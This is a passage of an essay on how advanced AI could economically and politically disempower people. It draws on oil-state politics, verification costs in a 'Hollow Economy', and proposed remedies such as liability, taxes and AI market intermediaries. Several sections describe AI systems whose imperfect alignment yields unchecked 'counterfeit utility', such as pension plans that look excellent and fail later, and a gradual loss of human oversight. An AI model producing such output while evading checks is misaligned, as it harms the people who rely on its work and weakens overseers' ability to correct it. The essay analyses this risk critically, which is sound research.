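Alexander doubted that such a loop would form. People founded the first companies to sell to people, and later companies sold to those companies, so every chain of sales should end with somebody who wants something. People should also ultimately own the shares, and an owner of the steel company would rather sell the spare steel than see it turned into more robots. He thought a loop could arise by accident if each company in a long chain served the next one slightly badly. If each of a hundred companies passed on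 99 percent of what the final customer wanted, only 37 percent would be left. But errors don't usually accumulate like this, because a company that gets the wrong steel can change its supplier.

In his most realistic example, which needs no robots, traders were considering platforms floating halfway between New York and London, where they could act on price differences sooner than their rivals. He wasn't sure which human need this served, but the platforms would have had human owners who hoped to profit. Human-detached activity can therefore grow even if people own every company, as long as the owners are competing with one another.

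By 2020, AI researchers had listed the economic displacement of people, along with careless races to develop AI, among the social conditions that could make a catastrophe more likely. They worried that people the economy no longer needed would have less power to insist on safety.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the argument. People steer the economy deliberately when they strike or boycott a company, but they have far more influence through ordinary work and shopping. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most people spend what they earn from work, so if AI took over that work, they would lose their influence as customers too.

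Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people are as rich as before or richer but control a shrinking share of a growing economy. In the absolute case, they can't afford basic needs, because automated companies outbid them for scarce resources such as land and energy. Suppose the people of a region spend $10 million a year renting its 1,000 acres, or $10,000 an acre. Later their incomes double and they can spend $20 million, but data-centre companies offer $180 million a year for land there. The rent rises to $200,000 an acre, so the people can rent only 100 acres, a tenth of what they had before.

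This example assumes that the region has no planning laws and that its people own none of the land. If they owned it all, the higher rent would make them rich.

### Whether being needed protects people

Being needed has often failed to protect people. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but treated them brutally, because those workers could not leave or refuse. People are safer when they can withhold something that others need, and their ability to do so depends on law and organisation as well as demand for their labour.

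Kulveit and colleagues argue that states expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. But Agustina Paglayan, whom they cite, found in a 2022 study that states tended to expand primary schooling after internal conflicts, to teach the masses to obey. Those rulers also needed people's cooperation, and they used schools to try to instill it.

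People also keep some protection when they stop being useful. Retired people do little paid work and don't serve in armies, yet public pensions are among the largest items in the budgets of rich democracies. Their votes explain much of this. But pensioners also live among workers who expect to retire one day, so their position doesn't show how a state would treat a population in which almost nobody was needed.

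The use of force shows most clearly why the need for people matters. In October 1989, East Germany sent thousands of police and troops to Leipzig, where about 70,000 people were demonstrating, and local commanders let the march pass. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. Soldiers and police often fire on crowds, as Chinese troops had done that June, but a ruler can't be certain they will. Machines that always followed orders would remove this uncertainty, and could do so even while most people still had jobs.

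### The comparison with oil states

A rentier state gets most of its income from rents such as oil revenue, so it has less need to tax its people. Kulveit and colleagues use such states to show how governments behave when they depend less on their citizens. Edelman and colleagues add that these governments have often neglected their citizens.

Equatorial Guinea fits this description. It discovered large oil reserves in the 1990s and became one of the richest countries in Africa per person, while most of its people stayed poor. Kuwait and Qatar fit it less well. They give their citizens free healthcare, schooling and often a government job, but little political power. In these two countries, citizenship has protected people better than economic usefulness has. Most workers are foreigners, and the economy depends on them much more than on the citizens, but they have weaker rights.

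Norway is the best-known counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it saves much of the revenue in a public fund. But it also taxes its citizens heavily and needs their work. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but it would be harder for a democracy to survive if the state no longer depended on taxpayers.

Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic. Michael Ross found in 2001 that countries with more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found in 2011 that growing reliance on oil did not generally make a country less democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that oil harmed democracy only from about 1980, after governments had taken control of their oil from foreign companies and begun to keep more of the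 profits. If they are right, the political effect of AI would depend on who collects the profits. A government that owned the AI companies could ignore taxpayers, but one that had to tax private AI companies would still need to satisfy a few powerful taxpayers.

Even governments that don't need taxes may provide for their people because they fear a revolt. When protests spread across the Arab world in 2011, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of new spending on housing, wages and other benefits. An automated army and police force would weaken this motive as well.

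The oil states are better evidence that people lose their political voice than that they go hungry. They are also an incomplete test, because even the richest still needs human workers and guards.

### Workers, owners and voters

So far AI has not removed the need for workers, though it may be reducing entry-level employment. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among 22-to-25-year-olds in the American occupations most exposed to AI. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly replaced work instead of assisting with it.

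Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that such an economy is near. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that companies will take decades to reorganise around AI, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it. If they are right, societies will have more time to respond, but the third step could still happen unless controlling AI remains a job for people.

The economist Pascual Restrepo accepts that AI may eventually do all the work that growth depends on. In the model in his paper *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), total wages end up at least as high as before, but labour's share of the economy falls towards zero because everything else grows much faster. This outcome is good for workers' incomes but leaves them relatively disempowered, since a strike by people who contribute almost nothing to output would have little effect.

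People could still own the machines. Shareholders don't need jobs to receive dividends, which they can spend as they like, or to vote at company meetings. But the richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorest half own about 1 percent. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) that if machines can fully replace labour, inequality will keep growing unless governments tax capital heavily. Ownership would therefore keep the economy tied to human wishes, but mostly those of a minority.

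Anyone with money would still benefit from competition. An automated bakery that sold stale bread would lose its customers to another, and cheaper production would lower the price of bread. Redistribution could give everybody enough money to be a customer.

Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution would shift the burden from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has to keep them productive and cooperative, but if they depend on its payments instead, it has power over them. Alaska is a mild example. It has paid residents a yearly share of its oil wealth since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that he was allowed to. Alaskans had both jobs and votes to respond with, while people who depended on such a payment for everything would have only votes.

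Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in early 2025. He doubted that people would gradually lose control if developers could cheaply make each AI system do what its user intended, because people could then rely on them to represent their interests. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that people can lose influence even while every AI system follows its instructions, because what is best for each person may be bad for everyone. Suppose ten million savers each ask an AI system to find the best returns, and the most profitable companies are those that lobby against taxes on AI profits. Together the savers finance a campaign against their own future benefits. An honest system could warn a saver about this, but if she alone sold her shares, she would lose money and the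 campaign would continue. But AI systems might also make it much easier for the savers to agree to act together. Neither Greenblatt nor Kulveit and colleagues can point to a case that settles which effect would be larger.

The question will be easier to study if statisticians collect data on AI's role in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount these systems spend without supervision.

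### The Hollow Economy

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, people lose control because they can't afford to check what machines do. The paper compares two costs for each task:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until errors show ÷ expert's experience

The cost of automating falls quickly as computing power and knowledge grow. But verification depends on human experts, who take years to train, and some errors take years to appear. A company will automate a task when AI is cheaper than a person, but it will check the result only if the check costs less than the company is willing to spend on safety.

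| | Product description | Thirty-year pension plan |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a person's work | $50 | $2,000 |
| Price of AI's work | $1 | $5 |
| Cost of checking it properly | $5 | $10,000 |
| Most the company will spend on checking | $20 | $500 |
| Result | AI does it and a person checks it | AI does it and nobody checks it |

The pension plan falls into what the paper calls the "runaway risk zone". The AI system may have produced a plan that looks excellent by every available measure and will fail in twenty years. The paper calls such output "counterfeit utility", and estimates its volume as

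harmful output = (1 − alignment) × (1 − share verified) × AI work

where alignment runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely AI systems follow human intentions. If AI systems do 1,000 jobs, people can verify 60 percent of them and alignment is 0.9, then harmful output is 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 40 jobs. Suppose AI work then grows tenfold, the verified share drops to 30 percent and alignment slips to 0.8. Harmful output becomes 0.2 × 0.7 × 10,000, or 1,400 jobs. Activity has grown tenfold and harm thirty-five-fold. The paper's name for an economy far along this path is the "Hollow Economy", where output booms on paper while people lose control of it and get less and less use from it.

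The paper gives two reasons to expect the verified share to fall. Young people learn to recognise mistakes by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer experts in the next generation. And when today's experts correct an AI system, their corrections help train its successor. Companies could use one AI system to check another, but systems with similar designs and training may miss the same errors.

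The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't estimate its size. The conclusion depends on verification costs falling more slowly than automation costs, which may not be true of every task. For example, a computer can check a formal mathematical proof, however long a person would need to follow it. The paper also predicts that measured GDP will soar as AI agents carry out huge numbers of transactions. Its example, high-frequency trading, is a poor one, because a trade between two firms adds little to GDP however often they repeat it. Buying the computers used for trading does add to GDP, and so does selling a household a bad pension plan.

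Such output can be human-detached, like pointless lawsuits between two companies' AI systems, or human-antagonistic, like the pension plan.

The paper's main remedy is liability. Suppose checking costs a company $50,000 and would prevent $200,000 of harm to other people. If courts make the company pay for all the harm it causes, it will check. If it expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, or $40,000, it saves money by not checking. An advantage of liability is that no official has to classify the company's products in advance. But it works badly for a pension plan that fails after the company has closed, unless the law also requires insurance.

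### Growth as the cause

Kulveit and colleagues regard today's economy as fairly well aligned with people and fear that AI will change this. O'Neill and colleagues think it is already misaligned, because it pursues growth while billions of people can't meet their essential needs and humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are estimated limits on safe environmental change. In their view, growth is the wrong goal, and AI would make the economy more effective at pursuing it. They recommend post-growth policies, which put wellbeing and the environment ahead of GDP. These include limiting total resource use, treating AI as a shared resource, and favoring AI tools that people operate over agents that act on their own.

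A cap on resource use would stop the steel and robot companies from expanding forever, but automated companies could still outbid people for the resources under the cap, such as land. Competition for a fixed prize also doesn't require growth, so trading firms would race one another for the same $8 million even in an economy that had not grown for fifty years.

O'Neill and colleagues also suggest that developing advanced AI in a growth-oriented economy would train it to pursue exponential growth. This doesn't follow, because an AI system need not share the goal of the economy it is developed in. A company that wants to expand might train a system to answer customers' questions, and that system need not pursue GDP growth. It is easier to defend their claim that competition rewards companies for putting speed and profit before safety.

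The two groups also disagree about redistribution. O'Neill and colleagues favour a wealth tax and a universal basic income if AI causes mass unemployment, partly so that people can still buy what AI produces. Kulveit and colleagues see that income as another form of dependence on the state. Both can be right, since a basic income would protect people from poverty without giving them a way to defend that income.

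### Which activity would grow

Human-antagonistic activity would not necessarily grow if AI made most workers unnecessary, because it needs victims who have something to take. The phone game can't sell extra turns to a player who has no income, and advertisers won't pay to reach viewers who can't buy anything. If people became poor, these businesses would shrink. They would do better if people lived comfortably on dividends or a basic income and had more free time. Political manipulation would remain profitable as long as votes mattered.

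Human-detached activity has no such limit, because companies can compete with each other over contracts, patents and trading profits no matter how poor everyone else is. The argument is therefore a better reason to expect more detached activity than to expect more antagonistic activity.

It is also unclear how much companies' dependence on human workers has restrained such activity. High-speed trading and engagement-optimised feeds both grew enormously despite it, and courts, regulators and departing users have done more to restrain them than any shortage of staff. But employees have sometimes mattered. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, gave journalists and officials thousands of internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenagers. A company staffed by AI systems might have nobody to leak such documents, unless developers designed the systems to report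 wrongdoing.

### Taxing activity by class

Edelman and colleagues devote one sentence to the idea of taxing human-detached and human-antagonistic activity more heavily. The tax would rely on thick models of value to identify the transactions that deserve the lower rate.

The case for the tax is strongest for contests. In the earlier example, four firms spent $6 million on lobbyists to win a bicycle licence worth $8 million. Suppose the government taxes lobbying at 100 percent, so that each dollar of lobbying costs a firm $2. A firm that spends *x* on lobbyists while the others spend *Y* now expects a profit, in millions of dollars, of

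8*x*/(*x* + *Y*) − 2*x*

and each firm's best choice is to spend $750,000 on lobbyists instead of $1.5 million. The firms still pay $6 million in total, but $3 million of it goes to the treasury and only $3 million to lobbyists. The licence is worth as much as before and each firm has the same chance of winning it. The tax has simply halved the waste.

A tax on harmful products is less precise. The player who valued the phone game's $10 pass at $15 later regretted it by $7. A $6 tax that raised the price to $16 would stop her from buying it and leave her $2 better off. A player who valued the pass at $20 and had no regrets would still buy it but pay $6 more. So would a compulsive player willing to pay $40, who would suffer the same harm and have less money left. The government could return the revenue to players or spend it on treatment, but the tax alone would not help the compulsive player,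 who needs help most.

The larger difficulty is distinguishing useful trading from harmful trading. In 2013 Italy introduced a small tax on high-speed traders who cancel or change most of their orders within half a second. Snipers and manipulators behave like this, but so do market makers who are trying to escape snipers. Such a tax can therefore fall on market makers unless the law exempts them, and an exemption gives every trader a reason to call itself a market maker.

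The classification of a consumer product may also differ from one buyer to the next. A fair tax on wine would need to distinguish someone buying it for a dinner party from someone dependent on alcohol. An AI system might be able to do this if it knew enough about each buyer, but many people would be more alarmed by a government having that knowledge than by wine going untaxed.

### Paying suppliers by results

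The other remedy would change what sellers earn money for. The Meaning Alignment Institute's *Market Intermediaries* (2025) starts from the observation that companies charge for things that are easy to measure, such as hours or subscriptions, but customers want things that are hard to measure, such as better health. A single customer can't negotiate a better contract, because no large company will write special terms for someone who pays it $20.

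A market intermediary would be an AI system that acts for many customers at once. It would interview them about what they want, group those with similar needs and negotiate for each group. Afterwards it would ask how things had gone and pay suppliers according to the benefit. Some industries already tie payment to results. For example, airlines can pay for maintenance according to whether their aircraft are able to fly, because this is cheap to check and matters to both sides. The Institute expects AI to make less tangible benefits cheap to check too.

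Its own example is car repair, where each garage would offer a floor price and a ceiling price. Suppose an intermediary acts for drivers of the same car model. It pays the garage the ceiling price for each car that still runs well after six months and the floor price for the others. The figures below are averages per car.

| | Careful garage | Careless garage |
|---|---|---|
| Cars that still run well | 90% | 50% |
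| Cost of the repair | $380 | $300 |
| Profit at a flat price of $400 | $20 | $100 |
| Profit with a floor of $250 and a ceiling of $550 | $140 | $100 |
| Profit with a floor of $380 and a ceiling of $440 | $54 | $110 |

Careless work is more profitable at a flat price, but careful work is more profitable with the wide range of prices. The contract each garage prefers also reveals its quality, since the careful one earns more from the wide range and the careless one earns more from the narrow range. Under these preferred contracts, drivers pay the careful garage an average of $520 and the careless one $410. For the extra $110 per car, they get 40 more working cars in every hundred. The careful garage is therefore the better choice if a car that keeps running is worth more than $275 to its driver.

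The contract also gives the garage a new reason to bribe drivers. A good report is worth $300 to the garage, so it could offer the driver of a broken car $150 to say that the car runs well, and both would gain at the expense of the other drivers in the group. The Meaning Alignment Institute recognises this problem and suggests using performance data as well as interviews. Such data may work for cars, but no sensor can confirm that an AI assistant has made someone's life better.

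Suppliers can also choose customers who will make them look good. The Institute cites health insurance as a precedent, but the American experience with Medicare Advantage is discouraging. The government pays private insurers in this program a fixed amount for each older patient, and more for patients with more recorded illnesses. The commission that advises Congress on Medicare estimated that in 2025 this would cost about $84 billion more than covering the same patients directly, because the insurers attract healthier people and record more diagnoses. An AI company that earned more when its users flourished would have a similar reason to recruit people who were already happy.

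To avoid this, the intermediary would have to measure how much better off users are than they would have been without the product. One reader of the proposal pointed out that a gym can't control whether its members turn up. Similarly, an AI assistant can't control whether its user falls in love or loses a job. The usual solution is to compare users with a randomly chosen group who don't have the product, but the effects may be small. Staying off Facebook for six weeks instead of one improved people's mood by 0.06 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 8,700 people to detect an effect of that size reliably. An intermediary that paid suppliers on the basis of smaller groups would often reward them for chance differences between the groups.

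The Institute planned a first experiment with 200 people for the summer of 2025. Its intermediary would ask participants what made their social lives meaningful, then match them with events and outings and route payments to the organisers. The Institute planned to measure, among other things, whether the intermediary avoided problems such as isolation and whether participants preferred its choices to their own. Two hundred people are enough to test whether the process works and whether people like it. But even with half of them as a comparison group, the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is larger than the average effect of psychological interventions to improve mood.

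Customers would decide what counts as a benefit, which largely addresses the concern about paternalism, but the intermediary would still have to turn their answers into a score. If a user says she wants to be closer to her family and to have more time alone, someone has to decide how much each is worth to the supplier. The intermediary would also hold intimate information about her finances and relationships. The Institute proposes that intermediaries be audited nonprofits with open methods, and that several compete in each market. Competition would let unhappy users leave, but it could also favour intermediaries that flatter users about how well their lives are going.

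If these problems can be managed, intermediaries could make human-antagonistic products less profitable. They would do much less to reduce human-detached activity, because two trading firms racing each other have no customer whose benefit anyone could measure. They also would not replace lost wages. An intermediary can help people get more for the money they have, but suppliers have no reason to negotiate with a group that has no money to spend.
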